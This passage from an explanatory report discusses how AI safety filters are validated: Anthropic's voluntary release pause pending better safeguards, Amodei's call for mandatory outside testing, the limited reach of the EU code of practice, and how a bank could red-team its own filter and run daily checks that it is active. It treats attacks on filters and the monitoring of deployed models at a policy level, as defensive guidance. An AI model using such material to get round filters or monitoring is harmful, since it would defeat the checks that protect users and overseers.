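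In this case, Anthropic had launches planned and was waiting for better filters, which reverses the usual argument for post-hoc methods, that a filter covers a problem until slower retraining can fix it. Building a filter that passes a demanding test can take a lot of work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

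The pause is the clearest case here of validation delaying deployment, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic made the decision. The passage CyberScoop quotes gives no error rate, pass mark or end date. The pause is also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it considers the filters good enough.

Amodei wants the law to go further. His proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Developers would then no longer be the only ones judging their filters. He also suggests blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

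### What an ordinary company has to prove

A bank that adds a system prompt and a filter to a bought model faces much weaker demands. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the safety chapter of the EU code applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Forum notes that filters and user monitoring may also be relevant to companies that build on other developers' models, but it sets no requirements for those companies. The bank must still obey other laws, including those on banking and data protection, but these do not set a standard for how well a filter should withstand attacks.

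| Source of the demand | Who has to meet it | Is it binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duty in the EU's AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Yes | The AI Office |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Providers that sign it | Signing is voluntary, and the code is one way to meet the duty | The AI Office, partly through reports from providers |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Nobody | No | Nobody |
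| Anthropic's policy and roadmap | Anthropic | The company sets and can revise them | Anthropic, with some outside reviewers |
| The bank's own release rules | The bank's product team | Only if the bank enforces them | Usually the bank's own staff |

*Will the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, argues that companies like the bank benefit indirectly because they inherit a model that has already undergone risk management and adversarial testing, which simplifies their own assessments. This is useful for dangers such as help with weapons, which the bank has neither the expertise nor much reason to test for.

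But the supplier's tests can't cover the bank's prompt, documents or filter. They also provide little evidence about the bank's particular risks, such as revealing one customer's account details to another. The frameworks and codes therefore don't apply to most of the companies that surveys found testing informally or without explicit criteria.

Lower demands make sense where the possible harm is smaller. The bank doesn't need thousands of hours of red-teaming, but some of the methods that frontier developers use would take it little effort. If it tries 300 varied attacks and its filter stops them all, it can be about 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind, though an attacker who adapts may still find one that works.

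The bank could also check that the filter is running by sending a test message once a day through its website, its app and any tools that staff or contractors use. The filter should block this message every time. A similar check on Anthropic's feedback platforms would probably have exposed the eleven-month gap almost immediately.
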